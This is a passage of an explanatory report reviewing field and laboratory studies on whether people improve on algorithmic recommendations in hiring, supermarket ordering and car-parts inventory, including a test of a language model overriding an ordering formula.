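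Dell'Acqua randomized whether each recruiter got a tool and how accurate the tool was. He told recruiters their tool's accuracy and gave them feedback on 12 practice applications before the 32 that counted. The results below adjust for differences between the recruiters.

| Tool | Tool's own accuracy | Adherence | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 |
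| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect | over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua focused mainly on people who accept bad advice because they have stopped paying attention. In his model, a recruiter can either check an application at a cost *C* and learn the right answer, or rely on the tool at no cost. If *C* is 0.1, she checks only when the tool leaves her less than 90 percent sure. A useless tool never makes her 90 percent sure, so she checks every application and makes no mistakes. She also makes none with a perfect tool. With a tool in between, she skips the check whenever she is more than 90 percent sure, and some of those decisions are wrong. Making a poor tool more accurate can therefore make the final decisions worse.

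Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than anyone else, which fits this account, but they did not open measurably more sections of it. They were one point more accurate than recruiters with the better tool, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). Their lead is clearer on a ten-point scale that also accounts for recruiters' confidence in each decision, but still borderline (*p* = 0.06).

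Overruling good advice did more damage. Recruiters with the better tool were right 74 percent of the time, but would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had always followed it. According to the adherence figure, they overruled it about 26 times in every 100 applications. Together, these figures imply that they corrected roughly 8 of its 15 errors and changed roughly 18 of its 85 right answers to wrong ones. They overruled about half of the wrong recommendations and only about a fifth of the right ones, so they had some ability to spot errors, but not enough to match the tool's accuracy. Recruiters with the near-perfect tool still overruled it 15 times in 100, although it had almost no errors to correct.

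Dell'Acqua's model cannot produce this result because it assumes that a recruiter who checks is always right, whereas real recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

For the weaker tool, the same arithmetic implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its 25 errors per 100. That is hard to believe, since recruiters were right only 72 percent of the time by themselves. The adherence figure for that group may be too low, and the breakdown for the better tool is only approximate, but the 11-point shortfall doesn't depend on that breakdown.

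Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may sometimes get better results by giving people a less accurate tool. His figures also suggest that an employer who cared only about accuracy could simply have used the better tool without recruiters, because that tool alone was right as often as recruiters who had a near-perfect one. However, the task was unusually favourable to software. It concerned one measurable skill, and the recruiters never met the applicants, so they had little chance to learn anything the software didn't have.

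Experienced recruiters seemed to benefit more than others from the weaker tool and less from the near-perfect one. About 72 percent of the recruiters said they had considerable experience in the field. With the weaker tool, these recruiters were 3 points more accurate than similarly experienced recruiters who had no tool, while the less experienced gained almost nothing. With the near-perfect tool, the experienced gained 11 points and the less experienced 17. Dell'Acqua argues that experienced recruiters are more willing to reject the tool's advice, which helps when the advice is poor and hurts when it is good. This is plausible, but the groups were small enough that the differences could be due to chance.

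### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

The best-known number on over-reliance in hiring is in the headline of Norton's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (2026). The research behind it is *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington and Indiana University. The participants were 528 people from an online panel, and the researchers invented both the applicants and the AI's advice, so the study did not observe real hires.

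For each job, each participant had four minutes to read five short résumés and choose three people to interview. One applicant was obviously unqualified, and the other four were about equally qualified. Names and club memberships suggested that two of those four were White and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. Any shortlist that left out the unqualified applicant therefore had two people from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group had two.

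Without AI advice, participants favoured the White applicants for high-status jobs, such as construction manager, 49 percent of the time. This rose to 90 percent when the AI recommended both White applicants and neither of the others, and fell to 9 percent when it did the reverse. For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper, participants followed equally one-sided advice about 85 percent of the time. Wilson and colleagues also tested less skewed advice, based on the behaviour of real language models. For high-status jobs, this advice favoured White applicants about 74 percent of the time, and participants favoured them 75 percent of the time.

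The 90 percent figure is the share of shortlists that sided with the AI under the most extreme advice. Participants who sided with the AI still gave the third place to someone from the other group. Applicants from the favoured group therefore made the shortlist about 95 percent of the time, and the others about 55 percent. If participants had always taken both recommended applicants and filled the third place from the other two, the figures would have been 100 and 50 percent. Human review thus reduced the group disparity only slightly, from 50 percentage points to about 40.

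Wilson and colleagues matched the résumés for quality, so nothing in them showed that a recommendation was wrong, and following it did not lower the quality of the shortlist. A group disparity becomes obvious only over many vacancies, and each participant saw just two with skewed advice. A professional who handles hundreds might notice it, and would usually see real differences between applicants. But the experiment gives good reason to doubt that a quick review of one case at a time will catch a group disparity among closely matched applicants. Official guidance on hiring software relies heavily on such reviews.

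In a 2025 press release, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, the University of Washington suggested that employers might include implicit association tests in training. These tests time how quickly people link a group with an idea, such as high status. Participants who took one before choosing applicants made picks that went against the usual stereotypes about 13 percent more often. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the case for this kind of training is still weak.

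### A job portal that hides gender

Professional recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job portal, reduced the disparity in their software's recommendations. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies from the portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and typically contact about 20 people for each vacancy. Since 2023, software has first offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they can skip. The search results hide names, photos and gender.

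Kaya and Bogers calculated the share of women in the database whom recruiters or the software selected, then divided it by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and 0.8 means that women's rate was 80 percent of men's.

| Who made the selection | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Software alone (its top picks) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all contacts | 0.85 |
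| – contacts from the list | 0.79 |
| – contacts from their own later search | 0.88 |

The contacts recruiters made from the software's list are the closest evidence here on overrides. For the same vacancies, the software's top picks had a ratio of 0.71, so recruiters who chose from its list reduced the disparity without being told anyone's gender. Kaya and Bogers do not know how, but they suggest that recruiters may have wanted a varied shortlist, consciously or not. They also found that the ratio rose as recruiters moved from glancing at CVs to deciding whom to contact, and took this as a sign that closer attention helps.

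They also conclude that recruiters and software together produced the fairest lists. This is harder to establish because recruiters chose when to use the software's list, partly according to the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked. The lead over manual search is only 0.04 (the paper's text gives 0.063, but its averages do not support that), and a different mix of vacancies could explain it.

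The ratio also compares the people selected with everyone in the database, qualified or not. If a portal has many vacancies for electricians, and most electricians are men, the ratio will fall below 1 even if recruiters are fair. Kaya and Bogers partly addressed this by comparing women and men within 87 job categories. Women had the lower selection rate in 85 percent of them, including childcare, where they supplied 64 percent of the CVs and the ratio was 0.73. The mix of occupations therefore does not fully explain the gap, although candidates within a category can still differ in qualifications.

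Jobindex does not learn whom its clients hire, so it is unknown whether the recruiters' choices were also better. Candidates' replies are limited evidence, but they gave no sign that recruiters had reduced the disparity by approaching unsuitable women, since vacancies with a higher ratio received slightly more positive responses from the people contacted.

### The same interviews, scored twice

In a field experiment run from Monash University, software favoured women more than recruiters did. For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States. A commercial AI tool and four professional recruiters separately scored 1,019 recorded interviews against the same criteria. The tool used only the transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings and did not know that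 software was also scoring the interviews. The recruiters had no chance to override the tool, but the experiment shows how their judgments differed from its scores.

Men made up 59 percent of the people interviewed, 63 percent of the tenth that recruiters scored highest and 42 percent of the tool's top tenth. That comparison is slightly unfair, because recruiters gave so many tied scores that their top tenth and top quarter had the same cut-off. In the top quarter, men's shares were 63 percent for the recruiters and 48 percent for the tool. On the ratio that Kaya and Bogers used, which here divides women's rate of reaching the top quarter by men's, the recruiters score about 0.84 and the tool about 1.54. The tool was therefore further from equal rates than the recruiters, but in women's favour. It also gave relatively high scores to Black and Hispanic applicants, who with other under-represented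 minorities made up 37 percent of its top quarter and 30 percent of the recruiters'.

We can't tell from unequal rates who was mistaken, since the women may have given better interviews. Avery and colleagues therefore checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles a year later. Applicants whom the tool scored one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 4 points for the same difference in recruiters' scores. When the researchers put both scores in one model, the tool's figure hardly changed and the recruiters' fell to about 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero. If finding a job is a fair measure of quality, a recruiter who moved the tool's scores towards her own would mostly have added error.

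That is a big condition, because a new job shows that an employer chose the applicant but not how well the applicant did the work. If those employers used similar software, the tool's scores might predict who found a job partly because the other software scored the same answers highly. Even together, the two scores explained only about 2 percent of the variation in who found a new job.

The recruiters' scores also showed signs of noise. Over the working day, the scores drifted, even though recruiters saw candidates in random order, and predicted new jobs less well. Recruiters' scores for later answers stayed close to their score for the first, with correlations above 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for the tool. Avery and colleagues think first impressions influenced how recruiters scored the rest of the interview. Some of the consistency may be genuine, because a person who answers one question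 well will often answer the next one well.

Some of the group disparity arose before anyone scored an interview. Of the applicants invited to a recorded interview, 40 percent completed it, compared with 68 percent of those invited to a live online interview. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, and higher scores for women do not help those who dropped out.

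### What the trials of AI interviewers test

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports one of two other field experiments that used AI to conduct interviews. The trial, with 70,000 applicants, compared those interviewed by an AI agent with those interviewed by a person. People made the hiring decisions for both groups, so the trial can show whether an AI interviewer gives them more useful information, but not whether they were right to reject a recommendation.

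In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly divided about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job into two groups. Recruiters chose finalists from the first group using résumés and a résumé score. An AI interviewed the second group, and recruiters chose finalists using its report and the interview's video and transcript. Interviewers who didn't know which group the finalists came from then passed 54 percent of those from the AI-interview group and 34 percent of the others.

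Each route had only 35 finalists, so the 20-point gap amounts to about seven people. Its standard error is 12 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −4 to 44. The result is encouraging for AI interviews but compatible with no benefit. Two of the researchers work for micro1, the company that makes the interviewing software and advertised the job.

A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it would still measure the effect of the whole AI route, not the effect of overrides alone. The route changed both what recruiters knew about applicants and which applicants they could choose from, since only 24 percent of those invited completed the AI interview. Recruiters may have followed the AI's reports closely or ignored half of them, and one could not tell which from the pass rates. To measure the effect of overrides, the researchers would have had to send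 some applicants to the final interview on the AI's assessment alone.

### When a second opinion is worth having

A human check can help most when the person and the tool make different mistakes. Suppose a tool and a recruiter each judge 100 applicants without seeing the other's answers, and each judges 80 correctly. The firm accepts every answer they agree on. When they disagree, it takes a second look, perhaps by phoning a former employer, and gets three in four of those cases right.

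| Their mistakes | Cases where they disagree | Right answers after the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Fall on the same 20 applicants | 0 | 80 |
| Overlap only by chance | 32 | 88 |
| Never overlap | 40 | 90 |

If a recruiter and a screening tool misjudge the same applicants, the recruiter's review corrects none of the tool's errors. This could easily happen when a firm trains the tool on its recruiters' past decisions, because the tool may learn their blind spots. Kaya and Bogers suspect something similar at Jobindex, where the software may have been trained on data from when recruiters could still see names and photos.

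The gain in the table comes from the second look, and disagreement is useful because it identifies the cases that deserve one. If the firm instead accepted the recruiter's answer whenever she disagreed with the tool, it would end up with all her answers, and 80 of those are right in every row.

A recruiter who makes different mistakes from the tool is a useful check on it only if the recruiter also has useful information about the applicants. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, the tool's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the recruiters' scores, while the recruiters' scores had a correlation of 0.66 with one another. A recruiter and the tool therefore disagreed more than two recruiters did, but the recruiters' scores added almost nothing to the prediction of who would find a job. Random scores would also contain very different mistakes from the tool's, and they would be no use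 for checking it.

To correct a tool, a recruiter also has to keep her own opinion after seeing its recommendation. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment treated the groups about equally when they had no advice, so they seemed able to correct a biased tool. Once they saw its advice, however, their choices mostly matched it. The recruiters in the Monash experiment never saw the software's scores, so their disagreements with it came from independent judgments.

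None of these studies links individual overrides to how well the people hired later did their jobs. To find out, an employer would need to record what the software recommended for each applicant, what the recruiter decided and why, who received an offer, who accepted, and how each new employee performed. Even then, the employer wouldn't know how the rejected applicants would have performed.

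## Do store managers improve on an automatic ordering system?

A store that changes a proposed order usually finds out within days whether it ordered too much or too little. Two studies have used supermarket records to judge such changes, with different results. In one chain, managers' changes compensated for costs that the software left out. In the other, staff were more likely to cut an order when the product had just sold out, and the product often sold out again.

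### From a forecast to an order

An automatic ordering system is software that forecasts demand and proposes how much of each product a store should order, usually to reach a stock target. Suppose a store sells about 6 jars of pasta sauce a day. Today's order will arrive in two days, and the next one can arrive three days after that, so the jars in the store and in today's order must last five days. The forecast for those days is 30 jars.

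Customers may want more than the forecast, so the system adds safety stock. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, use a standard ratio for this, *p* ÷ (*p* + *h*), where *p* is the profit on a jar sold and *h* is the cost of holding an unsold one. If *p* is 95 cents and *h* is 5 cents, the ratio is 0.95, so the store should have enough jars 95 percent of the time. If five-day demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 jars, this requires about 10 extra jars, which raises the target to 40.

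The system then subtracts what the store already has or has ordered:

Proposed order = target − stock in the store − stock on the way, rounded up to whole cases

The store has 18 jars and none on the way, so it needs 22 more. The sauce comes in cases of 12, so the system proposes two cases, or 24 jars. Rounding matters more for slow sellers. If the store sells three jars of capers a week, one case of 12 lasts four weeks.

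For food that spoils, *h* is much higher. If throwing away an unsold ready meal costs the store as much as selling one earns, the ratio is 0.5 and the safety stock is zero. The store should then expect to run out before the next delivery about half the time, so running out (a stockout) is not always a mistake.

Some companies use cruder targets. *The effects of integrating management judgement into OUT levels* (Syntetos, Kholidasari and Naim, 2016) describes an electronics manufacturer that averages a spare part's weekly demand over the last 24 weeks. For its top class of parts, it sets the target at 19 times that average, to cover nine weeks for delivery, two for the gap between orders and eight for safety. A part that sells 10 a week gets a target of 190, even if the printer it fits is about to go out of use. Managers can change the targets, and the company's records contain more than 4,400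 changes for about 1,800 parts.

A system that calculates each product's order separately can also fail to account for the labour of unpacking. If it times every order for the weekend rush, hundreds of cases may arrive on the same day, when staff are already busy with customers.

### Moving orders to quiet days

Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, compared an automatic ordering system's advice with managers' actual orders for 19,417 product-store combinations across five stores of a supermarket chain. The managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones.

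Suppose the system proposes 20 cases of tinned tomatoes for Friday and none for Wednesday. A manager might take 12 on Wednesday and 8 on Friday. The total is the same and some of the tins are in the store two days longer, but staff unpack most of them on a quiet day and the shelf is fuller before the weekend. An analyst who looked only at Friday would see only that the manager had cut the order just before the busiest part of the week.

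The managers' changes were not random. Case size relative to demand, shelf space, the variety of similar products and the uncertainty of demand helped explain which orders they moved, and they preferred to receive bulky items early. Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers were taking account of in-store handling costs and the extra sales from keeping shelves full, both of which the system ignored. They inferred this from which orders the managers moved, which is weaker evidence than a measured rise in profit.

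The researchers then turned the managers' habits into a rule. They used a regression to estimate how much each product characteristic influenced the managers' changes, and applied those weights to the system's proposals. In a 2007 working-paper version of the study, they describe this as mimicking the managers. The rule did better than the managers, spreading the handling work more evenly with a similar average amount of stock.

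This resembles the finding, reported by Kuncel and colleagues, that a formula built from an expert's own average weights predicts better than the expert. The managers' idea was good, but they seem to have applied it inconsistently, perhaps because nobody has time to reconsider thousands of products. A later study that followed the same design indicates that van Donselaar and colleagues analysed the overrides in three stores and tested the rule in the other two. If so, the rule did not do better simply because it had been fitted to the stores where it was tested.

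The comparison covered workload and stock levels, so it cannot show that the managers' remaining departures from the rule were useless. A manager who orders extra drinks for a street festival makes the workload less even, but she may be right to do so. The rule can replace only the adjustments she makes in the same way every week.

Software can also adjust orders to suit a warehouse's workload, which a manager who sees only her own store has no way of knowing. In a student thesis, *Order Advancement in a Multi-Item Two-Echelon System*, Ten Hagen (2022) developed a method that brings stores' orders forward to even out the work at a distribution centre. Applied to data from a large Dutch retail chain, the method halved the centre's capacity shortage without causing major problems in the stores.

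Ordering earlier than the system recommends is not always a good decision. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, found that store managers kept postponing orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. The researchers suspected behavioural biases. It is hard to distinguish, from an order log, a manager who panics about running out from one who is moving work to a quiet day.

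### Ten sold by noon

Sales records can mislead staff about how much to order when a product sells out. Suppose a shop is open from eight to four. It sells 10 ready meals by noon, and the shelf is empty all afternoon. The till records 10 sales, but customers would have bought 20 if they had kept buying at the same rate. Ordering software can estimate the missing sales by extending the morning's rate. An employee who takes 10 as the day's demand will think a proposal of 20 is far too high.

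If a store manager sells out of 10 units by noon and cuts the next order to 10, the shelf will be empty at noon again. The till will record another 10 sales, and her order will seem to have matched demand. Researchers call this censorship bias because the stockout hides part of the demand. Laboratory studies found it before anyone looked for it in shops.

Anchoring bias can lead to the same cut. An employee who usually orders 10 may treat that number as normal and distrust a proposal of 20, whatever she believes about demand. Software that accounts for lost sales will often raise its proposal after a stockout, so the two biases tend to appear together.

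In the recent study *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, Özdemir and Tenhiälä looked for both biases at an upmarket European supermarket chain. Their main data cover 20,787 ordering decisions over 12 weeks in three stores, for 472 packaged meats and chilled ready meals. In each store, one employee handled all the orders for a product group. These employees earned a fixed salary plus a bonus based on the store's annual profit, so they had no obvious reason to want empty shelves.

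Staff cut 21 percent of proposed orders for products that had run out in the previous seven days, compared with 15 percent for other products. Part of that gap has other causes, such as the system proposing larger orders after a stockout. After adjustment for these causes, a recent stockout raised the chance of a cut by 1.9 percentage points, on a base of 8.6 percent. The base is lower than the raw figures because it includes the many days when the system proposed nothing. The 1.9-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.2 to 3.7 points.

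Anchoring had a larger effect. The chance of a cut rose by about 3.5 percentage points each time the proposal grew by the size of the product's average recent order. In the example, that is an increase from 10 to 20.

Cuts that followed a stockout were much riskier than other cuts. In an otherwise average case, the researchers' model predicted a 37 percent chance of a stockout before the next possible delivery if the product had run out in the seven days before the cut, and a 15 percent chance if it had not. Both figures are for cuts, so the 15 percent is not the risk when staff follow the system.

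Some of the difference is not due to staff, because a product that has just run out is more likely to run out again even if nobody changes the order. In their *Online Supplement to Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, Özdemir and Tenhiälä estimate that a recent stockout added 6.5 percentage points to the risk of a new one when staff left the system's decision alone, and 22 points when they cut the order.

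### Did the staff know something after all?

Özdemir and Tenhiälä tested whether staff were correcting software that overreacts to stockouts. They could not see inside the system, so they made their own sales forecasts, with an allowance for lost sales. These forecasts were typically close to the system's proposals and slightly higher on average, so there was little sign that the system was ordering too much. Even after the researchers accounted for differences between the forecasts and the proposals, staff were more likely to cut an order after a recent stockout.

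They also considered the kind of behaviour van Donselaar and colleagues had found. Staff might have ordered extra straight after a stockout and then cut the next order to compensate, but they were no more likely to cut an order after raising the previous one. The day of delivery did affect how often staff made cuts, possibly because of the work of unpacking, but this did not explain the effect of stockouts either.

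The researchers found no clear increase in cuts when they counted only stockouts from the last day or two, which is harder to fit into the account. They suggest that people still remember the empty shelf clearly at that point. This is plausible, but the study has no data on what people remembered.

The estimates of new stockouts also depend on how well the model separates the effect of a cut from the reasons for it. The model uses factors that should affect stockouts only by influencing whether staff make a cut. Hot weather is one of these factors, but it could easily also change how many ready meals people buy. Several alternative models gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the finding comes from one bad assumption.

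### Which cuts would be worth blocking?

Özdemir and Tenhiälä simulated three policies, none of them tried in a store, that would stop staff from making certain cuts. They used data collected a year later from two more of the chain's stores, where staff made 842 cuts, 154 of which led to stockouts. Cuts below the average size of eight units counted as small, and those above it as large.

| Cuts blocked | Number | Followed by a stockout | Increase in profit from sales | Increase in stock costs | Extra profit per €1 of extra stock cost |
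|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 549 | 111 (20%) | 0.60% | 4.10% | €0.61 |
| Large | 293 | 43 (15%) | 1.34% | 3.58% | €1.55 |
| Made within seven days of a stockout | 128 | 51 (40%) | 1.05% | 1.02% | €4.26 |

The last column converts the two percentages into money, using the researchers' figure that profit on a unit averaged 4.14 times the cost of holding it, including expected spoilage. Blocking small cuts would have prevented the most stockouts but lost money, because the store would have bought a lot of extra food to save a few sales. Cuts made after a stockout were 15 percent of all cuts but led to 33 percent of the stockouts that followed cuts.

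Even so, 77 of those 128 cuts did not lead to a stockout, and blocking them would have left the store with food it did not need. The policy still pays in the simulation because a lost sale costs much more than a spare packet. Blocking a type of override can therefore be worthwhile even when those overrides are right more often than wrong.

The same figures can be used to estimate roughly whether the staff's cuts were worthwhile overall. Every cut was either small or large, so adding those two rows approximates a ban on all cuts. Such a ban would have brought in about €1.05 of extra profit for each extra euro of stock cost, which is close to breaking even. Blocking only the cuts that didn't follow a stockout would have brought in about €0.55. By this estimate, staff did better than the system when they cut orders for products that had not recently run out, but their losses from cutting orders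 for products that had were slightly larger than those gains. The estimate is approximate because the study gives the cost increases for the products affected by each policy, and these may differ.

The simulated gains also depend on what customers do when they find an empty shelf. Özdemir and Tenhiälä assumed that the store lost the sale. A stockout costs less than they estimated if the customer buys a different ready meal, and much more if she starts shopping elsewhere. Staff might also get round the rule, for example by waiting until the eighth day to make the cut.

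### Why the results differ

Managers in the first chain mainly changed when goods arrived, while the cuts in the second chain reduced how much the store had to sell. Ordering early does little harm when goods keep, and earlier field research, including the study by van Donselaar and colleagues, had concentrated on such goods. Ready meals that are ordered early may have to be thrown away, so the obvious precaution is to order less.

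The people in the two chains also had different information. A manager who moves tinned tomatoes to Wednesday knows that her staff will be busy on Friday, and the system had no data on that. An employee who cuts an order after a stockout often doesn't know how many sales the store lost while the shelf was empty, which the software has estimated. She is then working with less information than the software used, and nothing on her screen indicates this. The screen at the second chain showed past "sales", which was accurate, but staff could still mistake them for demand.

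Neither study measured the effect of all overrides on profit. Van Donselaar and colleagues judged managers by workload and stock. Özdemir and Tenhiälä judged staff mainly by stockouts and did not evaluate the orders that staff increased, about 6 percent of the system's proposals. Field research on vetoes of whole products and changes to sales forecasts comes closer to measuring the full effect on profit.

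### When software can read the context

A formula that uses only past sales can't account for the fact that a product is a swimsuit or that winter is coming. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can use such information, which might leave less for people to add. Baek and colleagues tested this in a controlled study with simulated ordering problems, not in working stores.

The first test compared only software methods, on 1,320 ordering problems, 600 of them based on sales records from the clothing retailer H&M. Each method's score was its profit as a share of the profit from meeting all demand with no stock left over. A standard ordering formula scored 0.445 on average. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.494 alone and 0.538 when given the formula's recommendation and allowed to override it.

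In that last arrangement, the model took the store manager's role and showed some of the same weaknesses as people. When demand varied only at random, the formula alone did better, because the model sometimes treated random variation as a trend. The model also adjusted too little to costs. When the ratio *p* ÷ (*p* + *h*) rose from 0.5 to 0.95, a store should have held much more stock, but the model working alone had stock left over in 74 percent of periods at the lower ratio and only 76 percent at the higher one.

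Next, 69 people in a classroom placed orders for a swimsuit, a blazer and trousers. Each person used a different, randomly assigned arrangement for each product. The table also gives the software's scores on the same products.

| Who decided the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model that saw the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
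| The same model, with advice from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person who saw both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |

People improved the results when they had the final say over the language model's orders, but not when they could only give it occasional advice. Their changes were often largest just after demand jumped. They ordered fewer blazers for the summer and more for the autumn. A quarter of the trouser orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on the way, so it proposed ordering too little. The language model did not always detect this, and people ordered more.

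The model had added these same kinds of reasoning to the formula. People were useful because they and the model sometimes missed different things. A recruiter's second opinion also helps when the recruiter and the screening tool miss different things.

Baek and colleagues also estimated how many people did better with the model's help than either they or the model would have done alone. Nobody ordered the same product both with and without the model's help, so the researchers compared the spread of scores in different groups. They estimated that at least 60 percent of people benefited with the swimsuit, at least 30 percent with the blazer and at least 36 percent with the trousers. These estimates depend on the largest gap between two groups of about 20 people, and groups that small will usually show some gap by chance. Only the swimsuit result is strong, and the swimsuit was also the only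 product with an average gain clearly above zero.

The formula in the experiment was easier to beat than a good supermarket system would be, because it started with five past demand figures and did not account for seasons or missing deliveries. The language models were fast, inexpensive versions, and newer ones perform better, so people might contribute less today.

The experiment also left out private information and hidden demand, which both matter in a shop. Everything participants knew about the product was also available to the model. The game showed them how much customers had wanted even when the shelf was empty, so they couldn't mistake 10 sales before a noon stockout for a full day's demand.

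## What happens to profit when merchants can veto or adjust the system?

Two experiments in the American car-parts trade measured how overrides affected profit. In one, merchants could veto the software's decisions, and their vetoes lost money on older parts but made money on new ones. In the other, merchants could change the sales forecasts the software used, and profit rose.

### Vetoes that counted in some stores only

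Merchants are head-office buyers who decide which parts a chain's stores will carry. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* explains why that decision was hard at the chain in the veto experiment. Each car model contains about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model. Drivers need their cars and won't wait for a back order, so a store without the part loses the sale. But parts sell so slowly that the industry turns over its stock only about once a year.

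The chain built software that used local car registrations, the weather and past sales to forecast demand for each part at each store. The software flagged poor sellers for removal, but merchants rejected more than half of its choices and kept the parts.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested whether those vetoes increased profit. For each part, the company picked a new random 15 percent of the stores and followed the software there, regardless of the merchant's decision. In the other 85 percent, the merchant's decision stood. One store could therefore follow the merchant on a fuel pump and the software on a wing mirror. The trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 parts. The main analysis uses the 4,397 parts that the software had flagged in at least 30 stores, because the others had too few stores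 to compare.

The merchants' vetoes reduced profit by 5.77 percent overall but raised it by more than 23 percent for growth-stage parts, meaning those new to the market.

Both results can be true because few of the parts were new. Suppose the parts in the trial would earn $100 in profit under the software's decisions, $5 from new parts and $95 from older ones. Vetoes that raise profit on the new parts by 23 percent add $1.15. If total profit still falls by $5.77, the vetoes must have reduced profit on the older parts by $6.92, or about 7 percent. At these rates, new parts would have to bring in about a quarter of the profit for the vetoes to break even. A company that honoured vetoes only on new parts would earn $1.15 more than with the software alone.

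The gain on new parts is better supported than the overall loss. The gain was clear in every alternative analysis the researchers ran, while the loss was only borderline in most of them, for example when they included parts flagged in few stores or assumed a higher cost of holding stock. However, the vetoes may have reduced profit by more than 5.77 percent, because the researchers measured profit part by part and so missed any benefit from filling the freed shelf space with something that sold better.

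### What merchants heard from suppliers

Software that learns from past sales has little data on new parts, and in the car trade this lasts for years. While a car is under warranty, its owner takes it to a dealer, who buys parts directly from manufacturers such as Bosch. An independent retailer sells hardly any of those parts then, but the manufacturer already knows which ones dealers are buying. Merchants told the researchers in interviews that they exchanged this kind of information with suppliers all the time.

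The experiment randomised vetoes but not conversations with suppliers, so it doesn't prove that supplier gossip caused the gain. The software may have been too quick to drop parts with no sales history. If so, a merchant would also have raised profit by vetoing every removal of a new part, even without knowing anything about the parts. The company could then get the same benefit by programming the software to keep new parts for a year or two.

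If this advantage came from suppliers, it may not last. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) describes software companies whose tools communicate and negotiate with suppliers on a retailer's behalf. A retailer could use such a tool to ask a manufacturer what dealers are ordering, though the manufacturer might tell more to a merchant it has known for years.

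### One part, two decisions

Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with one another, and the veto experiment avoids the main weakness of that approach. The same merchant's decision about the same part took effect in some stores and not in others, so differences between merchants, or between the parts they handled, cannot explain the result.

A retailer can keep a part in 850 stores and remove it from 150, but an employer cannot split a hiring decision this way because an applicant either gets the job or does not.

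The experiment tested only vetoes in which merchants kept parts that the software would have removed. It doesn't show whether merchants would have been right to drop parts that the software would have kept.

### Changing the forecast instead

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, ran a second experiment at a spare-parts chain, with 24 merchants and 17,476 parts. These merchants adjusted the demand forecasts that an inventory algorithm used to calculate what the stores should stock. The algorithm used its own forecasts for one group of parts and the merchants' versions for the other. Profit was 4.92 percent higher with the merchants' adjustments.

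A merchant who changes an input corrects one fact and leaves the rest of the calculation to the software, whereas a merchant who vetoes an output replaces the whole calculation. In a hypothetical example, a part costs the chain $40, sells for $60 and costs $10 a year to keep in stock. Each sale earns $20, so a store should carry the part only if it expects to sell more than one every two years. The software forecasts lower sales than that at all three stores below and flags the part for removal. Then a supplier tells the merchant that the part is failing 50% more often than expected.

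| Store | Software's forecast (sales a year) | Forecast after the supplier's news | Yearly profit if the store keeps the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | +$2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.45 | −$1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.15 | −$7 |

If the merchant raises the forecasts by half, the algorithm keeps the part at Store A only, and the chain earns $2. If she vetoes the removal everywhere, the chain loses $6. The supplier's news was true in both cases. She could have limited her veto to Store A, but only by doing the calculation herself, which in a large chain would mean repeating it for thousands of stores.

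Other research also favours using people's judgment as an input to the algorithm. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi's field experiment with a vending-machine business, found that workers were reluctant to follow advice on which drinks to stock, but became more willing once the algorithm took account of their own forecasts. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* found, in a laboratory experiment and a field study, that using human judgment to train a forecasting model gave more accurate results than letting people adjust its forecasts afterwards. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a method by Flicker that turns a manager's forecast into a range of likely demand and corrects it for bias. Across eight experiments, the method did better than both the managers' own orders and purely algorithmic ones.

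Merchants can't express every good reason for an override by changing an input. If a chain has promised garages that it will always carry a certain brake part, no honest sales forecast will keep the part on the shelf. A merchant who can change only the forecast may then enter a false one, which will mislead anyone who uses it later.

The veto experiment covered only parts that the software had already identified as poor sellers, while the forecast experiment also included the chain's best sellers. Their results therefore don't show that, in general, forecast changes make money and vetoes lose it. Neither experiment compared the two methods directly by giving the same merchants vetoes over some parts and forecast changes over others.

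### Where the adjustments paid

Kesavan and colleagues expected merchants to do best when they had a motive to take care and the opportunity and ability to improve on the software. They took a part's earnings as a sign of motive, its newness as a sign of opportunity, and its supplier's size as a sign of ability, since merchants may learn more from large suppliers.

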